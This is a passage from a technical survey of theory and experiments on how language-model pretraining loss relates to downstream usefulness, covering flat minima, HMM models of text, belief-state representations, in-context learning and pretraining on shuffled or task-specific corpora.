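Here γ is the coverage ratio from Theorem 4.1, p_b is the smallest total probability of the bulk words after any text, and Γ is the margin divided by the number of relevant words and by the largest weight. The theorem also requires the anchor's error to be small compared with Γ. The proof shows that a model can misclassify a text only if its word probabilities after that text are wrong by some minimum amount. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence for that text is then at least p_b²Γ²/288. Since ε is the average KL divergence over the corpus, only a limited share of texts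 can have a divergence that large.

The bound is proportional to ε, whereas the one in Theorem 4.1 depends on its square root, but it still requires an unrealistically small loss. With γ = 1, p_b = ½ and Γ = 2, the bound equals 288ε, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires an ε under 0.00035. The bound also applies only to tasks that depend on a few words. Wu and colleagues note that tasks with several steps of reasoning do not fit.

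### Word vectors that cover every direction

Word prediction may only weakly constrain some features, depending on the word vectors. Zhao, Chen and Du (2023), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, measure this with the least singular value ν of the final layer, which is the smallest change in the logits that a one-unit change in the features can cause. Suppose the vector for "great" is (1, 0), for "terrible" (−1, 0) and for "the" (0, 0.01). Changing the first feature by one unit changes two logits by 1 each, but changing the second by one unit changes only one logit, by 0.01, so ν is 0.01. A model could be badly wrong about the second feature with almost no effect on its loss, and a downstream task that depended on that feature would suffer.

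Zhao and colleagues prove that the excess loss on the downstream task shrinks in proportion to 1/(ν√n), where n is the number of pretraining examples, compared with 1/√m for ordinary training on m labelled examples. Leaving out constants, ordinary training on 1,000 labelled reviews gives 0.032. Pretraining on a billion examples gives 0.0032 if ν is 0.01, but 0.032 if ν is 0.001, which is no better than ordinary training. The pretraining loss does not determine ν, because the rescaling of features and word vectors that Wang describes changes ν without changing the loss.

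### Equal loss, unequal accuracy

These proofs show that equally good word predictors can differ in usefulness, but training might never produce the less useful ones. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* tested this on artificial text whose lowest achievable loss could be calculated, training networks almost down to that loss. The text came from a random grammar with 200 words, an HMM with 100 states, and a small OPT model restricted to 2,000 tokens. The grammar builds each sentence as a tree, and its downstream tasks were to name which of 50 grammatical symbols a stretch of the sentence came from.

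The researchers trained one large transformer normally. They trained another adversarially by repeatedly fitting a head to the downstream task and then updating the network's weights to make that head fail, while still minimising the word-prediction loss. They also tried a "look-up table", whose features are the true word probabilities at every position. The results table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on two of the grammar tasks.

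| Features | Pretraining loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarially trained network | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| True word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The two networks have almost the same loss, yet the adversarial one is about 7 points worse on both tasks. The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. The network's features must therefore be useful for some reason other than how closely they reproduce the probabilities. The results also imply that these tasks are not natural in the sense of Theorem 4.1, at least not with a small τ.

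Ordinary training choices had similar effects. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6 points on a grammar task and 4.0 on an HMM task. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, by 4.5 points on the HMM text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Loss and architecture both stayed the same during the longer training, so neither can explain the gains from it.

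### Flat minima

The paper explains this by arguing that training favours flat minima. Many settings of a network's weights can reach the lowest loss, but the loss rises much more steeply around some than around others. The researchers measured steepness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights a and b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give a loss of zero. The trace is a² + b², which is 2 for the equal weights and about 100 for the unequal ones.

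Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, computes each step from a small random sample of text, so its steps are noisy. In word prediction, the noise persists even at the lowest loss because the next word remains uncertain. The paper proves that the covariance of the noise at such a minimum equals the Hessian, and that over a long time the noise makes the weights drift along the set of minima toward those where the Hessian has a smaller trace. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with very small learning rates, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate variant.

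The measurements fit this explanation. On a third grammar task, the normally trained network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy on task B rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The researchers note that duplicating a small network's weights can turn it into a larger one with the same outputs. The larger architecture therefore contains the smaller one's minima and others that may be flatter.

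For a very small language, the paper proves that the flattest solution is also the useful one. The language, a variant of a Dyck language, consists of strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the network has to restore one hidden bracket. In "( ) ( _" there are two left brackets and one right one, so the answer is ")". The downstream task is to calculate the difference between the two counts in random strings, where it can be much larger than one. A one-layer transformer can solve the pretraining task with two neurons that count brackets. It can also solve it without learning to count, by using many random neurons whose weighted outputs happen to add up to the right answer on every training string.

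Neurons of the random kind often cancel one another. The proof shows that cancellation makes the trace larger, so the flattest perfect solution has no cancellation. Keeping that solution's neurons and refitting the output weights to n labelled random strings gives a model that makes no errors with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten strings. The theorem does not show that training would find the flattest solution. The drift result does not show this either, because this example uses squared error, which reaches zero at the minimum, where the noise also vanishes.

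Later evidence on flatness is mixed. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained masked-prediction models on strings that describe molecules. As training continued, the trace fell almost steadily along with the loss, but accuracy at predicting molecular properties levelled off or fluctuated. Across 36 such tasks, the correlation between the trace and accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from negative to positive. Flatness may still matter for language, since strings describing molecules differ from ordinary text, but it is not a general substitute for loss.

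### Why the architecture matters

If many networks reach the same loss, the architecture and the training method must determine which one we get. Researchers call this built-in tendency to favor some networks over others inductive bias. The strongest argument that theory must account for inductive bias comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one input, such as two crops of a photograph, and different features to different inputs.

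*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the label depends only on the first few. In altered copies of each input, all the other numbers are shrunk by a random factor. This preserves their signs, so a network can still identify each input exactly, even though the shrinking seems to mark those numbers as irrelevant.

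| Features | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal features | 4.939 | 100 |
| Spurious features | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear function of the input | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear function has the highest loss in the table but nearly perfect downstream accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raises the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points while hardly changing its loss.

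The spurious features come from taking any set of features and giving each input the features of some other input. Altered copies of the same input still get similar features and different inputs still get different ones, so the loss need not rise, but a suitable shuffle mixes the two classes at random in feature space. When altered copies of different inputs never coincide, any bound on downstream error that depends only on the data and the contrastive loss must also hold for these shuffled features, so it can guarantee little better than guessing. Linear functions of the input cannot carry out the shuffle, and Saunshi, Ash and colleagues prove a useful bound for them on the same example.

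They found similar failures in text. On the news-topic task AG News, a model that just averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy for every kind of text alteration they tried, though its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than the other networks'. For some alterations, a transformer reached a very low loss but failed to classify the topics.

Word prediction allows less of this shuffling. If two reviews have different next-word distributions, swapping their features changes the predictions and raises the loss. Shuffling leaves the loss unchanged only among texts with the same next-word distribution, or in parts of the features that the softmax ignores. This is why Theorem 4.1 needs no assumption about the architecture.

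Other researchers have included the network's architecture in the theory. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, prove that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Its features can therefore have far fewer dimensions than the data have clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that when the training examples are not diverse enough, contrastive loss fails to recover the underlying structure, however much data there is, unless the network itself rules out the wrong solutions.

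Image models pretrained on labelled photographs show the same tension. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 4,800 such models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on most other tasks levelled off at a value that depended on the task. The fitted curves predict that accuracy on many tasks would stay well below 100% even if pretraining accuracy were perfect. On the tasks that levelled off early, such as classifying images of bowel tissue, features from lower layers did at least as well as those from the last layer. Increasing the weight decay on the final layer could lower pretraining accuracy and raise downstream accuracy. But changes in model size, data and training time all moved the models along the same curve, so within one training recipe, pretraining accuracy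 predicted downstream accuracy well.

### Loss and downstream scores in larger models

Language models with lower loss generally do better on other tasks, but the gains on any one task are often hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results by Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, or fell at least part of the way. Lower loss still helped on some of these, since a sudden jump is also an improvement.

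The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models pretrained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models did better when the two groups were compared at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code. A theorem that assumes a small ε for one distribution of text does not show which model is better for a task that draws on another.

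Part of the irregularity may therefore come from comparing models trained on different data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) report that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this finding as a working assumption when choosing between designs by testing small models.

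Even when the training data is identical, a model with lower pretraining loss can do worse on other tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models, pretrained with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Lower loss usually went with better reasoning, but in three of the groups, some models had a lower loss and a worse downstream score than others. The weight decay that minimised pretraining loss was not always the best for fine-tuning.

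Sagawa and Kojima's chemical models are the clearest case of features becoming less useful as the loss falls. Increasing model size, the amount of data or the length of training on its own lowered the loss. Larger models usually did better on downstream tasks, but longer training usually did not help. For 26 of the 36 tasks, the accuracy of a linear head on frozen features tended to get worse as the loss fell, and downstream performance peaked before the model had seen all its training data once.

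Lower loss goes with better accuracy on other tasks more reliably when the differences in loss are larger. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that seven models trained on altered copies of their text had a lower loss than an ordinary baseline and beat its average accuracy of 41.0% on five tests. The seven models ranked differently by loss than by accuracy, but the paper treats single test scores at that scale as too noisy for fine comparisons.

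Average loss may predict usefulness as well as it does because different models learn things in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The loss falls smoothly, but the models learned different tasks at different times, with copying first, simple facts later, and multi-step arithmetic among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. If this holds for most models, those with the same loss will usually have similar abilities, although the definition of the loss doesn't require this.

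### What a guarantee based on loss can cover

Two models can give every word the same probability after every text and still have different features. The features can differ by a shift or a rescaling, and the earlier layers can hold quite different information. Because the two models have the same loss, any guarantee that depends only on the loss must hold for both. A guarantee about the features is therefore limited by the worst model with the same predictions, and Theorem 2 shows that this model's features can be useless for classifiers that compare logits with fixed thresholds.

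A classifier on the probabilities would give the same answers for both models, so a guarantee based on loss can cover that classifier. When the loss is not quite minimal, the guarantee also needs the conditions of Theorem 4.1. A theorem about the features people actually use has to add an assumption about the network, such as an anchor vector, diverse word vectors or a flat minimum.

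## Is text enough like a hidden Markov model?

Wei and colleagues prove their theorems for text generated by a hidden Markov model. People don't write by moving at random between a few hidden states, but the model could still be close enough to real text to be useful. Researchers have checked this by measuring how strongly distant words depend on each other and by searching trained networks for the state probabilities the theorems rely on.

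### Dependence between distant words

The usual measure of dependence is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent.

In the two-state example of praise and complaint, the probability of praise τ words after a word in the praise state exceeds its long-run value of ½ by ½ × 0.84^τ. Once the two words' states are nearly independent, their mutual information is proportional to the square of this deviation, because the deviations sum to zero and the first-order terms cancel. Each additional word of distance therefore multiplies it by about 0.71. The mutual information between states is 0.60 bits for neighbouring words, 0.022 bits for words ten apart, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits for words a hundred apart. It is even lower between the words themselves, since each word depends on the rest of the text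 only through its state.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that mutual information eventually falls exponentially with distance in every ergodic HMM with finitely many states. (In an ergodic chain, every state can lead to every other, and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle.) In the typical case, the probability of state b at τ words after state a is b's long-run probability plus one term for each eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. Each term is proportional to the τ-th power of its eigenvalue. These eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the terms shrink as τ grows. The term with the largest eigenvalue, λ, shrinks slowest and eventually dominates, so mutual information falls in proportion to λ^(2τ). Extra states can bring λ closer to 1 and delay the decline, but it is still eventually exponential.

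Real text does not seem to behave like a hidden Markov model. Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in Wikipedia, a French corpus and English articles from Slate, and found that it fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to d^(−α) at distance d. Some of the long-range dependence came from peculiarities of the samples, such as web markup in the Wikipedia text and poems in the French corpus. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia curve but expressed doubt that the method would show a power law in standard natural-language text.

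Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used far more data, about a billion pairs of characters. In the web corpus C4, they found small but significant dependence between characters thousands of positions apart. The mutual information followed a power law with α of about 0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distances, so it fell by only about a quarter when the distance grew tenfold. In Wikipedia text, the dependence was weaker and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

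When four language models were tested on contexts of different lengths, their predictions of C4 text kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although on poetry the improvement did seem to level off. In an HMM whose probabilities are all positive, the benefit of older words would shrink exponentially with their distance.

The evidence from grammar is weaker. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the dependence between parts of speech and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential, with a reduced chi-squared of 0.26 for the power law and 0.98 for the exponential. A value near 1 usually counts as an acceptable fit, so this result favours the power law but doesn't rule out the exponential.

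The reason dependence declines so slowly is also unsettled. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes hierarchy as a common explanation, and Lin and Tegmark show how it could work. Suppose a grammar builds text as a tree by repeatedly replacing each symbol with two new ones. Two symbols 1,000 positions apart then typically have a common ancestor about ten levels up, so the path between them has only about 20 steps. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance, and dependence falls exponentially with the number of steps, then dependence falls as a power law with distance. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* tested whether dependence falls exponentially with the number of steps in the syntax trees of real sentences, and found that it falls as a power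 law instead. One premise of the usual explanation therefore does not hold, at least if the trees are syntax trees.

### What a memory or more states would cost

The exponential theorem does not cover the memory-augmented HMM of Wei and colleagues, because its memory never changes, so the chain cannot get from every state to every other. Mutual information in such a model falls at first and then settles at a constant, since even distant words share the same memory. A power law with an exponent of 0.12 is nearly flat, so over a few thousand characters a fixed memory approximates C4 much better than a plain HMM does. Part of the long-range mutual information may come from differences between documents, since a page full of code has an unusual mix of characters throughout.

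A single fixed variable is not enough, though. Scheibner and colleagues consider text in which such a variable sets the word frequencies and nothing else connects the words. Predictions would improve only until the model had identified the variable. Since the loss on C4 has not levelled off, they conclude that the uncertainty left after that would have to be below half a bit per character. At five characters per word, that is at most 2.5 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely words. Wei and colleagues' model also has a syntactic state, which narrows the choice, but topic and grammar together surely leave more uncertainty than that.

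Several variables that change at different speeds would do better. If four variables change on average every 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words, the dependence between words is a sum of exponentials that can look like a power law over the whole measured range. But if each variable has ten values and there are 50 grammatical roles, the HMM has 500,000 states, more than BERT's 30,000 tokens, so non-degeneracy fails. Theorem 4.3 requires independence only for the values of one memory cell in selected grammatical roles, but it assumes that the memory is fixed, so it does not cover a topic that changes.

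Wei and colleagues themselves expect a realistic HMM to have more states than words, because HMMs predict text better as their number of states grows. In the extreme case, each state could record all the recent symbols. Lin and Tegmark calculate that recording the last 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of only four would take about 10⁶⁰² parameters. Shai and colleagues point out that a large enough HMM can generate data of any sophistication if it need not be ergodic. So the claim that text comes from an HMM means little unless the number of states is limited, and the recovery theorems are useful only if the states that matter for the label produce recognisably different words.

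### Hidden states inside trained networks

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on small HMMs and found that the activations encoded the posterior over hidden states. The three-state HMM was a demanding test because each word updates the posterior differently, and applying the updates in every possible order scatters the posteriors over a triangle in a fractal pattern. A linear function of the activations reproduced this pattern in detail. When the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which input, the best linear function sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

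A transformer cannot easily compute these posteriors in the textbook way, updating each one from the last, because its attention layers combine information from all earlier words at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention heads carry out a parallel, partial version of the update. They predicted the attention patterns and the layout of the activations by modifying the equations for optimal prediction to account for this constraint. So a network can represent something close to the posterior without doing the exact inference that the prompt-tuning theorem assumes.

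*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) also bears on the problem of too many states. It describes networks trained on sequences that combine the outputs of five independent hidden processes, each with three dimensions, into a vocabulary of 432 symbols. A posterior over all combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate posteriors need only 5 × 2 = 10. The network's activations had 120 dimensions per layer, but during training 95% of their variance came to lie in about ten, with the five processes in perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks with room for the full posterior gave similar results. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned separate posteriors at first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and used more dimensions later.

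If networks treat language in the same way, they would need 49 + 299 + 2 = 350 dimensions, instead of 44,999, for an HMM with 50 grammatical roles, 300 topics and 3 attitudes. The separate posteriors would fit in BERT's 768 features, and a linear classifier could read the attitude while ignoring the role and topic. This would not help Theorem 3.3, which uses only word probabilities, but it could help explain why the ordinary features work better than the theory of word probabilities suggests. The smaller representation loses no information only if the variables are independent given the words, and topic and attitude in real reviews probably are not.

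These sequences do not resemble language, but the model-written text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* comes closer. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a planted variable with eight possible values pushed its activations in a different direction for each value. The variable kept each value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. A 110-million-parameter model was then trained from scratch on the documents. A linear function of its activations identified the variable's current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. The linear function explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's posterior.

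A comparison model learned from text in which the hidden variable jumped to any value instead of a neighbouring one. On the original documents, it still identified 52% of the values and explained 41% of the variation. Most of the success therefore comes from distinguishing eight kinds of text by their recent words, and only a little from learning how the hidden variable moves. The experiment shows that a network finds such a variable when there is one. But the experimenter planted this variable, an ergodic Markov chain, so the result does not show that ordinary text contains one.

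In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for posteriors over hidden states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on real text, by searching its activations for groups of features whose values fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as probabilities over a few states would. Of 13 promising groups, five passed a test in which the position within the shape had to predict the next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Pushing the activations towards a corner also changed the text convincingly in only one group. Its corners seemed to correspond to third, first and second person, but the evidence for the second-person corner was weak. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary text, so there is no correct posterior to compare these shapes with.

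The closest match to the film site's problem is an experiment in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), which stopped a language model after each sentence of a story and had it rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. A linear function of the model's activations on the story alone, without the rating question, predicted these ratings well. Adding a "happiness" direction to the activations changed the ratings accordingly. The model evidently keeps a running estimate of emotional tone in a form that a linear classifier can use. The experiment doesn't show whether this estimate changes by the amounts Bayes' rule would require, because it compared the activations only with the model's own ratings.

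### Learning from examples in the prompt

People can also adapt a language model without further training by putting a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a large model continues with "Polish".

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, extend the hidden-variable account to this case. In their model of text, each document has a hidden concept θ, such as "short biography", which sets the transition probabilities of an HMM. The concept stays the same throughout the document, and a good next-word predictor has to infer it. A predictor that matches the corpus exactly therefore computes

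p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt), with the sum over all concepts θ.

Suppose some documents in the corpus follow a name with a nationality and others follow it with an occupation. If each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the nationality concept, three examples favour that concept by 1,000 to 1, and the weighted sum over concepts is almost entirely its prediction.

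The difficulty is that a prompt joins examples in ways that real documents rarely do. A real biography would follow "German" with an occupation, not with "Mahatma Gandhi", so this join is improbable under every concept. If each join were 20 times as probable under the wrong concept, it would outweigh the tenfold evidence inside each example, and more examples would make the prediction worse. Xie and colleagues therefore require the evidence within an example to exceed a bound on the misleading evidence from the joins. They measure the evidence within an example by adding up, over its words, the KL divergences between the concepts' predictions. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, they prove that the most probable output becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows (Theorem 1). Longer examples contain more evidence, so they make the condition easier to meet.

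They tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the corpus had only one concept, when its transitions were random, or when the prompts used concepts that were not in the corpus. The theorem doesn't explain everything in these experiments. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but their average accuracies were 81.2% and 84.7%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

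The unchanging concept makes this source of text non-ergodic, like the fixed memory of Wei and colleagues. In a single ergodic HMM, examples far back in the prompt would soon become irrelevant. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that next-word training on non-ergodic text necessarily produces models that adapt to their context. With synthetic data, they reproduce loss falling as a power law with position in the context. So the long-range dependence that counts against plain HMMs as models of text may make in-context learning possible.

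A model pretrained on real text also provides some direct evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The activations for different means lay along a curve, and a linear classifier trained on nearby means worked only around those means. The activations can therefore encode a hidden variable that no single linear direction captures over its whole range.

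### Do large models reason like Bayesians?

If a model treats a list of examples as independent draws from one unknown source, Bayes' rule implies that their order should not affect its predictions. It also implies that examples sampled from the model's own predictions should not change its later predictions on average, because they contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. For example, suppose a coin has shown 35 heads in 50 flips, and a Bayesian started by regarding every bias as equally likely. The probability of heads on the next flip is 36/52. If the Bayesian samples that flip instead of observing it, the probability of heads on the following flip is 37/53 after a sampled head and 36/53 after a sampled tail. The average of these, weighted by 36/52 and 16/52, is again 36/52.

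In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models extend lists of coin flips, normally distributed numbers and data from a small artificial diagnosis task, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. After 50 real flips, most models stayed within the expected range while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 generated flips, more of them drifted outside it. With the normally distributed numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the diagnosis task. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 about the coin's bias also fell more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

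That conclusion holds for Bayesian models that treat the data as independent draws, a narrower class than the one Xie and colleagues describe. In an HMM, the next word and the word after it generally have different distributions, so an ideal Bayesian predictor for HMM text would fail the martingale test too. A model trained on web pages could reasonably allow for a pattern in a list of zeros and ones. But users of a clinical tool know that the order of the patients is irrelevant, so a model whose prediction depends on it is wrong for their purpose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained on instructions, so their failures are weaker evidence about pretraining than those of the other models.

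*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but proposes measuring how much they worsen the model's predictions. If the model's probabilities stay close to a Bayesian's in KL divergence throughout a sequence, its total prediction loss can also stay close to the Bayesian's, even if the model fails every exact test. This standard is more useful for the hidden-variable account because a classifier needs only an approximately correct posterior.

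The failures may also be partly temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled independently from the model removed most of the early shift. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty. If so, the later stability depends on what is in the prompt and need not come from a fixed belief the model held from the start.

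## Pretraining that helps without the relevant text

The sentence-completion and hidden-variable accounts both attribute the benefit of pretraining to accurate word probabilities for real text. If they are right, a model should gain much less from a corpus of scrambled sentences, from a few megabytes of text, or from sequences that contain no language. Researchers have tried all of these, and the models often kept much of the benefit.

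### Scrambled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words within every sentence of a 16-gigabyte corpus of books and Wikipedia, so that no word kept its place. They pretrained RoBERTa-base on the shuffled text and then fine-tuned it on sentences in normal order. For comparison, they made a second corpus by drawing words at random according to their overall frequency, which removes any connection between the words of a sentence as well as their order. The table gives accuracy in percent. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

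| Pretraining text | SST-2 | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 83.2 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None | 82.0 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words lowered the average score by 3.3 points, and drawing words at random lowered it by 18. Shuffling intact groups of four words lowered it by only 1.3 points.

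The shuffled model predicts English poorly. Sinha and colleagues hid the verb in sentences where another noun stands between the verb and its subject, and checked whether a model gave the correct singular or plural form the higher probability. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, where chance is 50%. Such a model has a large excess loss on real text, so Theorem 4.1 guarantees nothing about it.

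A defender of the sentence-completion account can reply that a natural task needs only a few word probabilities. The words "creaks" and "joy", in any order, are evidence about whether "great" or "terrible" fits a blank, so a shuffled model could still rank "great" and "terrible" correctly. This is plausible for sentiment and topic, but it does not follow from the theorem.

The hidden-variable account explains these results better. Shuffling a sentence keeps its words together, so a model can still use them to infer a variable that stays fixed throughout the text, such as sentiment. Drawing words at random from the whole corpus removes every such variable, so the account predicts no benefit. Pretraining on text made this way indeed raised scores on SST-2 and PAWS by only one or two points over no pretraining.

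PAWS is harder to explain because "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so any posterior that ignores order is the same for both. Yet pretraining on shuffled text provided 33 of the 38 points that normal pretraining adds. The model must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning, and Sinha and colleagues confirmed that PAWS scores fall when the fine-tuning sentences are shuffled too. (Other researchers suspect that flaws in the dataset inflate the scores.) The theorems in both accounts leave out full fine-tuning, so neither explains why pretraining on scrambled sentences made it much easier to learn about order afterwards.

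### Order that survives the shuffling

The scrambled corpus also kept some information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed next to each other in the right order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. A linear classifier on the shuffled model's frozen features correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no position information.

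Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tasks. On two of them the shuffled model was only 1.75 points worse than the normal one, but on a group that included yes/no questions, reading comprehension and pronoun puzzles, the gap averaged 8.1 points. One puzzle is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," where a reader needs the word order to tell who did the explaining.

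The words of an English sentence often determine their order, though. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) gave a pretrained model the words of a sentence in random order and had it search for the most probable arrangement. Shuffling the inputs lowered scores on nearly all of a standard set of language-understanding tasks, but the drop was small or absent after the model had rearranged the words. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that a reader needs the actual order, not the most likely one, and that their shuffled models' failure on verb forms shows the models had not reconstructed the actual order.

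*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested models on word analogies and found that shuffling words changed the scores only slightly, sometimes for the better, while removing position information lowered them substantially. This does not settle the matter, because the tasks may not need word order, the models may hardly rely on it, or shuffling may leave enough of it intact.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

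The film site could also skip the large corpus and pretrain on its own reviews. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tried this with ten classification datasets in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. For each dataset, they started from random weights, pretrained on the texts without the labels, and then fine-tuned on the same texts with the labels. Their main model was a small ELECTRA with 14 million parameters, which learns by identifying words that another network has filled in. The table compares accuracy, in percent, after pretraining on different texts.

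| Pretraining text | AG News | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| The dataset's own text | 94.3 | 90.7 | 78.4 |
| An equal amount of Wikipedia | 93.5 | 89.2 | 78.6 |
| 13 GB of books and Wikipedia | 93.7 | 90.3 | 82.3 |

The AG News texts take up only 27 megabytes, about one five-hundredth of the large corpus. Models pretrained on a dataset's own text outperformed the standard model on seven of the ten datasets, and on five of the ten with the larger RoBERTa-base.

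A network pretrained on 27 megabytes of text predicts general English much worse than one pretrained on 13 gigabytes. But the bound in Theorem 4.1 depends on ε/γ, and γ is 1 when the corpus and the task have the same texts. For film reviews in a general corpus, γ was at most about 0.0001, so a model pretrained only on reviews could have 10,000 times the excess loss and still get the same guarantee. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for hidden-variable models assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same source. Both accounts are therefore consistent with a small but relevant corpus working well.

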